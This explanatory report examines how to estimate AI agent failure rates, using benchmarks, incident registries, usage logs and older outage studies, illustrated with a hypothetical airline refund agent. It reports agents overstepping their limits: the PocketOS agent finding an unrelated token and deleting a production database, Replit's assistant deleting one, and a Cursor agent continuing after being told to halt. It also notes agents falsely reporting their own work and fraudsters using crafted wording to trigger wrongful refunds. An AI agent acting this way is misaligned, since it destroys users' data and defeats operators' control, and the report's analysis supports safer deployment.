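| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 44.7% | 48.3% | 88.3% | 85.9% |

The mix of reading questions doesn't affect every model as much as it affects GPT-4o. When the researchers raised RACE-H's share of the reasoning tasks from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's reliability in that domain fell sharply, but Sonnet 4.5's barely changed because its scores on the two reading tests are similar.

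However, the paper's overall results don't match this table. GPT-4o's scores average about 68% with the paper's own weights, yet the paper reports an 80–87% chance of success on the next task for every model and ranks GPT-4o second. The experiment is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement of these models.

A simulation gives a clearer test because the true reliability, 58.6%, was known. The methods used 1,900 simulated results. Given the correct mix of tasks, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. A much simpler Bayesian model with no hierarchy gave 57.8%. HIP-LLM was not clearly more accurate, but it showed how much the estimate depended on the prior.

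Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents from the method's scope because an agent's memory and tools can make one task's outcome depend on earlier ones. They suggest future versions could track a hidden state that changes during an interaction and affects the chance of failure. The airline could use the current version only if it reset the agent completely between customers.

### Whose tasks does the failure rate describe?

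Xingyu Zhao, one of HIP-LLM's inventors, argued in November 2026 that a model has no single level of reliability, and that a claim about reliability has to specify the users, the service they need, what counts as a failure, and the version of the system. Zhao's article proposes a research programme and contains no new data.

It adds a second layer to the operational profile, because people express the same request in different ways. If P(d) is the share of requests of kind d, and K(x | d) is the share of those requests that users express in the form x, then:

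failure probability = Σ P(d) × Σ K(x | d) × F(x)

Suppose an agent fails on 1% of bereavement requests in standard English and 20% of those in a mixture of languages. If a tenth of an airline's customers mix languages, the agent fails on 2.9% of the airline's bereavement requests. At an airline where half the customers do, it fails on 10.5%.

Zhao illustrates the final decision with a customer-support service that is acceptable only if it causes serious failures in at most 2.5% of conversations. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support accepting the service. If the conversations were independent, 12 failures in 667 would give these figures. At the same failure rate, the company would need to test roughly 1,400 conversations to bring the upper limit down to 2.5%.

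For the same reason, a benchmark score is not a field failure rate. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail. Many benchmarks resemble the first kind, in which testers deliberately choose difficult or unusual cases.

Suppose a benchmark for the airline's agent has equal numbers of cancellations, date changes and bereavement fares. The agent fails on 1%, 2% and 30% of these respectively, so it would fail on 11% of the benchmark but only 2.6% of real requests. A benchmark that left out bereavement fares would instead make the agent look too reliable. The airline could correct the first estimate by weighting each failure rate by that request type's share of real use, but it couldn't correct the second this way because it would have no data on bereavement fares.

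### Adversarial inputs

An operational profile can stay stable only if users don't deliberately choose requests that make the system fail, but fraudsters do. Suppose one strange wording always makes the agent pay a refund it should refuse, and honest customers use that wording once in 10 million requests. Even a representative test of 4.6 million tasks would have only a 37% chance of including it. If fraudsters discover the wording and send it ten times a day, the agent's failure rate rises to about 1%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

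A longer test doesn't solve this problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that stricter testing cannot by itself constrain an attacker who acts after the test has ended. The airline would need to monitor the agent in use or restrict what an attacker can do. Zhao likewise argues that a low average failure rate doesn't establish security, which needs a separate case based on the worst an attacker could do.

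The number of attempts an attacker gets also matters. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task. In one example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each step. The paper calculates how many more attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The agent could make at least 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

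The same mathematics would apply to a fraudster trying to get past four checks at the airline. Making him start again after each failed attempt would make it considerably harder for him to get through. But the calculation assumes that his chance of passing a check is never higher than it was in the test, and it may be higher if he learns from his failures.

Attackers also weaken the argument for testing only the 1% of requests that a proof doesn't cover. The calculation relied on those requests being rare, and fraudsters would have a reason to make them common. A refund limit that the payment tool enforces on every request doesn't depend on how rare those requests are.

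## What can the records of agent incidents show?

The airline can only test for failures that somebody thinks of. It could learn what else might go wrong from the records of other companies' agents. Several groups collect public reports of AI incidents, and two collections from 2026 deal specifically with agents. The collections are good evidence that certain kinds of failure happen, but they can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

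### How the collections are built

Most collections start from news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best-known general databases. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit reports and on human editors to decide what to include, and it held 1,460 incidents when the paper was written. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news articles, then held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

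The OECD's total is larger partly because its monitor may count one event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

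Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for *The Agent Incident Registry*, a collection of AI agent incidents. The sources included incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations and court records. The search produced 602 candidates, and merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record had to have a retrievable source and a supporting quotation. An attack counts as one record, however many victims it has.

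Many of the records involve no actual harm. For example, a researcher may show that a malicious email can make an agent leak data, and the supplier may fix the weakness before anyone exploits it. Kumar and colleagues therefore distinguish realized harm, which a real person or organisation suffered, from a demonstration that harm was possible.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm |
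|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The agent itself acted in 380 of the 487 records. In most of the others, the agent was attacked or a person acted on what it wrote. Excluding systems without generative AI, which are mostly physical machines, leaves 336 records, and 81 of those (24%) involved realized harm.

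About a quarter of the records (81 of 336) describe realized harm, but this share depends heavily on who publishes, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often agent failures cause harm. One security research website supplied 75 of the records, none of which involved realized harm. Without that website the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%. The labels are also partly a matter of judgement. One person assigned or settled them all, and they were checked by a second person who could see the first person's choices. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

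Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied what goes wrong between agents and the people who use or encounter them. They searched 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection, for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates and reading the source reports, they kept 695 incidents. They also checked 280 random records that the search had passed over and found 23 that qualified, so the search probably missed about 230 in all.

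The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 categories, and an incident could belong to more than one. They also coded the system's autonomy in each incident as low if the user was involved in each of its actions, and high if it worked on its own between contacts with the user.

| When the problem arose | Category | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | Agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 | 91 |
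| | Unclear where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | Unclear that it was an AI, or what its role was | 88 | 25 |
| | User could not easily pause or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| | User could not see what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |
| After an error | Nobody noticed before the error had effects | 152 | 38 |
| | No chance to stop a visible failure | 60 | 54 |
| | Attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
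| | No effective way to repair the harm | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifted from the agent's role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| | User became dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |
| | Permissions spread beyond their original purpose | 44 | 28 |

This study defines agents much more broadly than this report does, including voice assistants, companion chatbots and a car's driver-assistance system. Of its 695 incidents, 453 had low autonomy, so chatbots strongly influence the overall ranking. Unclear sources of information rank second among problems overall but third among the 242 high-autonomy incidents, behind failures that nobody had a chance to stop. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe which failures became public and do not estimate how common each one is.

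### Why the counts do not give a failure rate

Mengesha and colleagues identify three things that affect the number of incidents in a database:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose recorded incidents double in a year while use triples. Incidents per use fall by a third if the share of incidents that get recorded stays the same, but they could fall much further or even rise if that share changes.

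| Share of incidents recorded | Actual incidents | Incidents per use |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Double | Fall by a third |
| Halves | Quadruple | Rise by a third |
| Doubles | Stay the same | Fall by two-thirds |

The share of incidents that reach a database can change a lot, because each incident must pass several stages first. Mengesha and colleagues list six. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. If half of the incidents that reach each stage pass it, 1 in 64 reaches the database. If 60% pass each stage, about 1 in 21 does, so the count would roughly triple without any change in how often agents fail.

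Incidents are also much more likely to reach the databases if the harm is sudden and dramatic and the people harmed speak English and can attract attention. If the airline's agent insulted a passenger, the conversation might be in the news by evening, but journalists might never hear about it underpaying thousands of refunds by a few dollars each.

The mix of sources also changes from year to year. If a registry records 20 harmful failures and 20 research demonstrations in one year, then 20 harmful failures and 80 demonstrations in the next, total records rise from 40 to 100 and the share with harm falls from 50% to 20%. The only change is that researchers published more, but the rising total could be read as a sign that agents are getting more dangerous, and the falling share as a sign that they are getting less dangerous. Kumar and colleagues found that the yearly totals and harm shares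 in their registry shift with the mix of sources, so they don't treat either as a trend in risk.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how the rate of incidents had changed for generative AI as a whole. They combined incident reports, lawsuits and companies' moderation figures into an incident index, and users, messages, computing volume and business spending into a usage index. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose nearly fourfold and the usage index about nineteenfold, so incidents relative to use fell by about 80%.

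Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two of the data series each time, and it fell in 44 of those versions. The decline therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of series, but this check can't correct for a bias that several of them share. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing in the news-based data. A fivefold fall in the share of incidents recorded would account for the whole decline. In the one comparison that used a single company's data for both incidents and use, OpenAI's moderation actions per message fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. Generative AI has probably become less likely to cause an incident each time someone uses it, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The usage figures also come mostly from consumer products, so they are weak evidence about agents.

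Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had three times as many conversations seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2025 as in 2024, while the number with a harmful response rose by a factor of about 1.7. That would mean the rate of harmful responses fell by more than 40%. However, they calculated the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure share from OpenAI's own tests, so the fall in the rate comes from those tests. The incident databases supplied only a minimum count.

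### The apparent effect of autonomy

Realized harm occurred in 8% of the registry's records about assistants and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, which seems to show that more autonomous agents are more dangerous. The table divides the same 336 records into real events (attacks in use and failures with no adversary) and reports by researchers (disclosures and demonstrations).

| Autonomy | All records with harm | Real events with harm | Researchers' reports with harm |
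|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for important actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Nearly all the records about assistants are reports by researchers, which rarely involve harm. More than half of the records about fully autonomous agents describe real events, which usually involve harm. Within each type of record, harm has little connection with autonomy. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the share of records involving harm for the full registry, as if every autonomy level had the same mix of sources. The shares were then 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from least to most autonomous.

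So the registry doesn't show whether autonomy makes harm more likely. The airline might still have more wrongful payments if its agent stopped asking for approval. To find out, the airline would need to compare failures per task at each level of autonomy on similar work, and the registry doesn't record how many tasks agents performed.

### What aviation does with voluntary reports

Aviation has long had the same problem. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA does not verify them. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns that some people don't report events because they don't know about the system, don't feel motivated, or don't think the event was serious enough. It therefore generally advises against using the reports to determine distributions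 or trends, but says they could be very effective for identifying hazards.

Agent incidents can be used in the same way, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test hides an attacker's instruction in the data that a tool returns, so none could reveal failures like the 92 in the registry that involved no adversary, 87 of which caused harm. An airline that relied on such tests could add cases with ordinary requests, excessive permissions or a half-finished booking.

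Calculating a failure rate requires a reliable count of failures as well as a reliable measure of use. NASA also surveyed pilots between April 2001 and December 2004 about their flying hours and the safety events they had experienced. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that a National Academies committee reviewed the survey and concluded that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends. The committee found some implausible answers. On one question, 240 pilots reported a total of 928 landings on a runway that another aircraft was occupying or crossing, and 20 of those pilots accounted for 54% of the landings. The committee also found that pilots had rounded their flying hours and their numbers of events.

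Mandatory reports, such as those that telephone companies file after large outages, depend less on individuals choosing to report. A telephone company also knows how many customers it serves, so it can turn the number of reported outages into a rate. California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars came close to the ideal because they included the miles driven.

Reporting rules for AI are much narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU requires reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems and the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, but it doesn't require authorities to publish them. California's law, and a New York law that takes effect in 2027, cover only a few leading developers and extreme events. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents. Wrong refunds issued by an airline's AI agent would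 probably fall outside all of these rules.

### Exposure data for agents

The companies that supply agents have much better data on use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to assess 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents. Claude classified 73% as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The study doesn't show how many of those roughly 8,000 irreversible actions were mistakes. Anthropic also couldn't reliably link separate calls into tasks, so an agent that made 100 calls to finish one job would count 100 times as much as an agent that needed only one.

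Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and judged whether the user had achieved their goal. Among users with at least intermediate expertise in the task, 91–92% of sessions were at least partly successful. Only 28–33% were verified successes, which also required firm evidence such as passing tests. The failure rate for the same sessions could be 8–9% or about 70%, depending on how failure is defined. The 70% figure is probably far too high, because a session can succeed without leaving proof in the transcript.

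Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted the times a developer visibly corrected a coding agent or objected to what it had done, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They found 16,118 such episodes in 20,574 sessions, or 78 per 100 sessions. This count excludes nearly half of the episodes a model first identified, which a filter rejected. Without the filter, the rate would have been 145 per 100. In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer or lost trust. The overall rate fell over time, but agents' false reports about their own work made up a growing share of the episodes.

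| Source | Unit of use | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, customers' agents | Tool call | The action appears irreversible | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Turn (the work after one prompt) | The user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Session with a clear goal | Not even partly successful | 23% for novices, 8–9% for intermediate users and above |
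| Tang and colleagues | Session | The developer visibly corrects or objects | 78 episodes per 100 sessions |

The airline could not use any of these figures to predict how often its refund agent will fail. Except for the figures on tool calls, they all come from coding, where the user can often see the work and object to it. An interruption also may not mean that anything went wrong. Users interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information in only about a third of cases, and in another 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

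A measure of use can also change without warning. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 635,886 sessions of coding agents on GitHub, including those that ended in errors. The number of sessions rose sharply for two weeks from 24 November 2025, and 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions in that period were requests to review code. Such requests were rare at other times, so GitHub had probably recorded them differently for a while. If none of these review requests had failed, including them would have made the failure rate per session look 65% lower.

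The mix of users can change too. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions that developers chose to share, reports that its measure of agents' coding efficiency rose from 44.3% to 59.4% between its April and September releases. Meanwhile, the collection grew from 205 software projects to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The agents may have improved, or the new projects may have been easier.

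Insurers could eventually provide rates for other kinds of work, since they know both how many customers they cover and how many make a claim. But Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from agents currently falls under general policies that neither mention nor exclude it, which makes losses from agents hard to separate from other losses. Companies' financial filings are a poor substitute. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to US investors, but it had no data on what the incidents cost. It also left out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

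For now, the airline's best source is its own log. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends using companies' internal audit data and recording near misses, which are failures that someone catches before they do harm. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 large refunds, of which 20 are wrong, and a supervisor stops 18 of those 20. The agent's failure rate is 2%, but only 0.2% of the refunds lead to a wrongful payment. If the supervisor becomes less careful and stops only 10, wrongful payments rise from two to ten. An airline that recorded only wrongful payments would think its agent had become five times worse, even though the agent's failure rate was still 2%.

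## Do agent incidents have the same causes as software outages?

Incident records can show how an accident unfolded, though not how often agents fail. They are most useful for agents that change live systems. Suppose the airline gives an agent the job of an operator, someone who keeps its booking system running by doing things like installing updates, changing settings and deleting old data. Since 1985, studies of outages (times when a service is unavailable or badly impaired) have found that many begin with a change or an operator's mistake. An agent that does an operator's job should therefore have similar accidents.

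### What causes outages

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, analysed failures of computers made by Tandem, his employer. Tandem duplicated the important parts of its machines so that a spare could take over when one broke. Over seven months, customers with more than 2,000 systems reported 166 failures, or about one per system every 7.8 years. Gray excluded systems with recurring early bugs in new products, and failures of disks that had no duplicate, which left 107 failures. System administration, which covers maintenance, configuration and operators' commands, caused 42% of these, and software caused 25%. Hardware caused 18% and the environment 14%, according to Connect2NonStop's *System Outages*.

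Hardware caused a small share of the outages because spares took over when parts failed. Gray calculated that the sample had about 50,000 hardware faults, and fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service.

Software sometimes causes more outages than operators do. *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* (Gray, 1990) found that software caused 62% of reported outages and operations 15%, though customers underreported problems in operations. Gray had suspected in 1985 that operators were less likely to tell Tandem about failures they had caused themselves.

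*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) examines 138 failures that affected users at three internet services. Operator error was the leading cause at two of them. At all three, more than half of the operator errors behind these failures were wrong configuration settings. Operators mostly made these errors while making changes such as replacing hardware or installing new software. At the third service, network problems caused 76% of the failures. Oppenheimer and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that service's better-tested software and greater number of spare machines, but also to its staff making fewer day-to-day changes.

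Hardware and software components failed more often than operators made mistakes. At the first two services, 501 component failures led to only 96 failures that users could notice, because other machines took over. Extra machines helped much less with operators' mistakes, since operators tend to edit files that affect the whole service. If an operator at the airline enters a wrong fare rule, every server will apply it, including the spares.

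The largest of these studies, *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016), used 1,247 public reports, made up of news stories and companies' own accounts. They covered 597 unplanned outages at 32 services, including Gmail, Facebook and Netflix, between 2009 and 2015. For 355 of the outages, nobody had published a cause. The table gives the nine most common causes of the other 242. With the rarer causes included, the shares add up to more than 100% because one outage can have several causes.

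| Reported cause | Outages | Share of the 242 |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 54 | 22% |
| Network | 52 | 21% |
| Software bug | 51 | 21% |
| Configuration | 34 | 14% |
| Too much traffic | 31 | 13% |
| Failure of another service | 28 | 12% |
| Power | 21 | 9% |
| Security attack | 17 | 7% |
| Human error | 14 | 6% |

An upgrade or a configuration problem contributed to 81 of the 242 outages, about a third. Human error seems rare by comparison, but the researchers recorded it only when a report mentioned it. If a company blamed "a configuration problem", the researchers did not guess whether a person or a program had caused it. More than half of the recorded human errors happened during upgrades or configuration.

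Gunawi and colleagues also point out that automation had moved some mistakes from people into scripts. At Dropbox, for instance, a faulty upgrade script reinstalled machines that were in use and held live data. Some failures typical of human operators were therefore already coming from software before agents were introduced.

### Failures during changes

Google's records give the clearest evidence about changes. Google writes a post-mortem, a detailed account of what went wrong, for each new kind of large network failure. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei et al., 2016) analysed all 103 post-mortems from a two-year period. In nearly 70 cases, a management operation, such as an upgrade or repair, was in progress on the part of the network that failed.

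That would mean little if operations were always in progress everywhere. Google scheduled 58 network operations in a typical week, and some lasted for days. If operations were under way on 10% of the equipment at any moment, 70 failures during operations and 33 at other times would mean that equipment failed about 19 times as often during an operation. If operations covered half the equipment, it would have failed only about twice as often. Govindan and colleagues warn against calculating a failure rate per operation from their figures, because Google doesn't write a new post-mortem when an old failure recurs. They also note that the operation was not always the root cause.

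Some individual cases leave little doubt, however. Engineers planning work on a power supply estimated that it would reduce a network's capacity by about 30%, but it reduced capacity by more than 50%, leaving too little for normal traffic. In another case, a script for upgrading control software disconnected a whole group of servers from Google's long-distance networks because engineers had recently introduced a new way of combining links and the script still followed the old sequence of steps. In a third, somebody wanted to take two devices out of service, but a wrongly set wildcard (a symbol that stands for many names at once) took out hundreds.

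Making fewer changes has its own risks. Gray found that Tandem's new and changing systems failed more often, which was a reason to leave a working system alone. But many outages came from known bugs that Tandem had already fixed, because customers hadn't installed the fixes. Most customers were slow to install fixes and relied on the spare parts for protection in the meantime. Google instead prefers to make small changes continuously, trying them on a small part of its network first. Each policy suited its situation, since Tandem's customers could wait for the next major release, whereas Google's traffic was growing too fast to leave the network unchanged.

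### Backups that fail when needed

Gunawi and colleagues investigated why services with many spare machines still had outages. They found that a spare helps only if the system detects the failure and switches to the spare, and the spare itself works. They call these three steps the failure recovery chain.

They found outages caused by problems at each step. At one service, monitoring software missed a memory leak (a fault that makes a program gradually use up a computer's memory) that eventually crashed the system. At others, backup generators failed to start, or the main and reserve network devices had the same memory bug.

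If each step works 95% of the time and the steps are independent, all three work 86% of the time (0.95³), so about one component failure in seven would still cause an outage. These percentages are invented, but they show why adding spares may not help much. Another spare server is no use if the monitoring software doesn't detect that the first server has failed.

Oppenheimer and colleagues describe how one of the services they studied lost a database during the study. The service kept a tape backup and copied the database to a second machine every night. The tape backup hadn't run for a year and a half, but staff considered this a low priority because they had the second copy. One night, the disk with the original failed. Later that night, before anyone noticed, an operator erased and reinstalled the second machine, destroying the last copy.

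### Young and mature services

New products accounted for about a third of the failures Gray counted, which suggests that systems become more reliable after their early problems. But Gunawi and colleagues found outages in cloud services of every age, including 24 in 2014 at services that were nine years old. They suspect that large, mature services receive more press attention, and they didn't adjust for how much each service was used, so we can't tell from their counts whether old services have outages as often as new ones. Old services may keep having outages partly because companies keep changing them.

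All of these outages happened by 2015, before companies used language models as operators.

### Predicting agent accidents

If an agent in an operator's job has similar accidents, most should have the following features:

- The accident happens during a routine change.
- The change affects more of the system than the agent or its user intended.
- Nothing in the surrounding software stops the change or delays it.
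- A backup that should have limited the damage is missing, out of date or hard to reach.

The first is a weak test, since an agent that can only read data can't delete any. The others could easily turn out to be false. For example, agents might mostly damage things within the area they were supposed to work on, or cause damage that can be quickly repaired from ordinary backups.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

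PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes the accident of 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

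The agent found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also be used to delete data. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database, which customers were using.

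The volume's backups disappeared too, and the most recent copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars whose reservations no longer existed. Crane spent the day helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), agrees about the command and the token. It adds that a person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions through the API had no such delay. Railway recovered the data, and PocketOS had it back two days later, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

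The accident has all four predicted features. The agent was doing routine work, and it affected production when it was supposed to be working in staging. Railway's API carried out the command without requiring confirmation, and the backups weren't available when PocketOS needed them. The loss also resembles the database story from 2003, in which an operator erased the last copy without knowing that the original had failed, although at PocketOS a single command made both the original and the backups unavailable.

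The two companies disagree about who was responsible for what.

| Issue | Crane (PocketOS) | Abdelwahab (Railway) |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Railway didn't let customers limit a token's powers and didn't warn them how much it could do | Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious |
| The deletion | The API should have required a confirmation that an agent can't complete | The API had always carried out authorised commands immediately, as customers' scripts expected |
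| The backups | Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so deleting one deleted both | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept separate copies at another site |
| The agent | It broke rules that it had been given, despite Cursor's advertised safeguards | It misjudged deletion as a reasonable step in its task |

Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data, which explains some of the disagreement about backups. Both have a stake in who is blamed, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting to people who use agents. Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as apparently admitting some blame. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and now also delays deleting backups.

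The cause a study assigns to the PocketOS accident depends on its classification rule. Oppenheimer and colleagues attribute a failure to the first component that fails in the chain of events, which here would probably be the agent. They report that Gray used the last component instead, which here might be Railway's API or its backups. Two accurate databases of the same agent accidents could therefore differ on whether most were caused by AI or by ordinary software.

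### Replit, Cursor and Amazon

In July 2025, Replit's assistant deleted a production database. This incident also fits the pattern, because the assistant had the access to delete the database and its instructions did not stop it.

Crane describes an earlier accident with Cursor in which code, not just an instruction, should have restrained the agent. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to limit an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. In December 2025, an agent deleted files and shut down running programs although the user had told it to halt. A member of Cursor's team then acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. This account comes from an angry Cursor customer, but if it is right, the accident happened both because the model ignored an instruction and because an ordinary software fault let it act anyway.

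A disruption at Amazon Web Services led to a dispute like the one over PocketOS. Press reports tied the disruption to Amazon's coding agent, while Amazon attributed it to access settings. Both explanations can be true, because an agent's bad decision can only do damage if its access settings allow it.

The agent failures that become public are mostly destructive ones, which tend to require broad permissions and poor backups, so these accidents can't be used to estimate what share of all agent failures follow the operator pattern. They show that these old weaknesses can turn an agent's mistake into a serious accident, but not that most agent mistakes depend on them.

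### A study of 150 incidents

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) examined a broader collection of incidents that includes less dramatic failures. The 150 incidents occurred in systems where at least two AI components work together, such as a model and a search tool. Of these, 97 came from public reports about 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. Each incident had a documented root cause and had either affected users or triggered an alert to on-call engineers.

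The researchers sorted the incidents by the part of the system where the failure began.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common type | Incidents of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (finding documents for the model) | 38 | The search index is out of date or no longer matches the rest of the system | 16 |
| Generation (the model's output) | 31 | The model invents an answer from irrelevant documents | 12 |
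| Tools | 29 | A slow tool holds up other parts of the system | 10 |
| Orchestration (the code that directs the steps) | 28 | The system repeats a failed step endlessly | 9 |
| Integration (passing data between components) | 24 | Data changes type on the way | 8 |

Tools, orchestration and integration account for 81 of the incidents, or 54%, and their most common problems also occur in ordinary software. In one case, a tool returned badly formed data and the system kept retrying all weekend, which cost $2,400. A limit on retries, which programmers have long used in systems without AI, could prevent this.

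Some failures that seem specific to AI began with an ordinary change. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index using a new model for turning text into numbers. The part of the system that converted users' questions still used the old model, so the search began returning irrelevant documents. The language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained. Gunawi and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake in cloud services, where an engineer changes one component's configuration without updating the components that depend on it to match.

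In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing its health checks. Conventional software can fail this way too. At one service that Oppenheimer and colleagues studied, an operator turned off a program on a mail server without realising that the server needed it to check who had written each message. The server then discarded users' newsgroup posts without an error message, and staff found out only because users noticed that their posts were missing. But this kind of failure may be more common with language models, which can turn almost any input into a plausible answer.

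The study can't test the prediction about changes directly, because it classifies incidents by component and not by what was happening at the time. The stale or mismatched indexes and the eight incidents in which a tool's interface changed make up 16% of the total. Probably at least that share began with a change, since other categories may include some too. The 16% isn't comparable with Google's figure of nearly 70%, which includes every failure during an operation, whether or not the operation caused it.

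Paul and Nandy left out failures with external causes, such as a cloud provider's outage, unless the AI system's design made them worse, so we can't tell from the shares whether outside services cause more failures in AI systems than in other systems. The company reports came from only a few organisations, and most of the open-source reports involved two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex.

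One of the paper's examples also can't have happened quite as described. A threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between a Python program and a TypeScript one, and then failed an equality check. Both languages normally store these as the same number, so the check would have passed. Some other difference may have caused the failure, but the mistake is a reason to be cautious about details that outsiders can't check.

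### Causes without a clear precedent

The outage studies already include failures caused by acting against an instruction, although this is the most obvious candidate for a new cause. An ordinary script can't read a rule, restate it correctly and then do something else, but people can. In a 2014 outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, an operator didn't follow the upgrade procedure and switched on a change for one type of storage when the company had tested it on another.

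The PocketOS agent also may not have broken an explicit rule as clearly as Crane suggests. When he asked it to explain the deletion, it quoted a rule against running destructive "git" commands unless the user requested them. Git tracks changes to code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. A sensible person would have understood that the rule's purpose covered a database too. Still, the agent partly failed to apply a rule to a case it didn't mention, and more precise wording might have helped. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, which it clearly broke if its explanation is correct.

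The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but that explanation is weak evidence. A language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible reason, whether or not that reason played any part in its decision, so the log of its inputs and actions is better evidence. Human operators can misremember too, but investigators can at least ask them what they knew at the time.

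The PocketOS agent's search for a token seems more unusual. Operators in the outage studies generally made mistakes with access they had for their jobs, while the agent went looking for access that nobody had given it for the task. Gunawi and colleagues list 13 causes of outages and Govindan and colleagues list 19, but neither list has a category for this. The nearest is a security attack, but the agent was trying to help its user.

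An employee will usually leave a key in his desk if he doesn't need it for today's work, but an agent may treat any key it can find as available. The airline would therefore have to count every credential its agent could reach, including those in forgotten files, as one of the agent's permissions.

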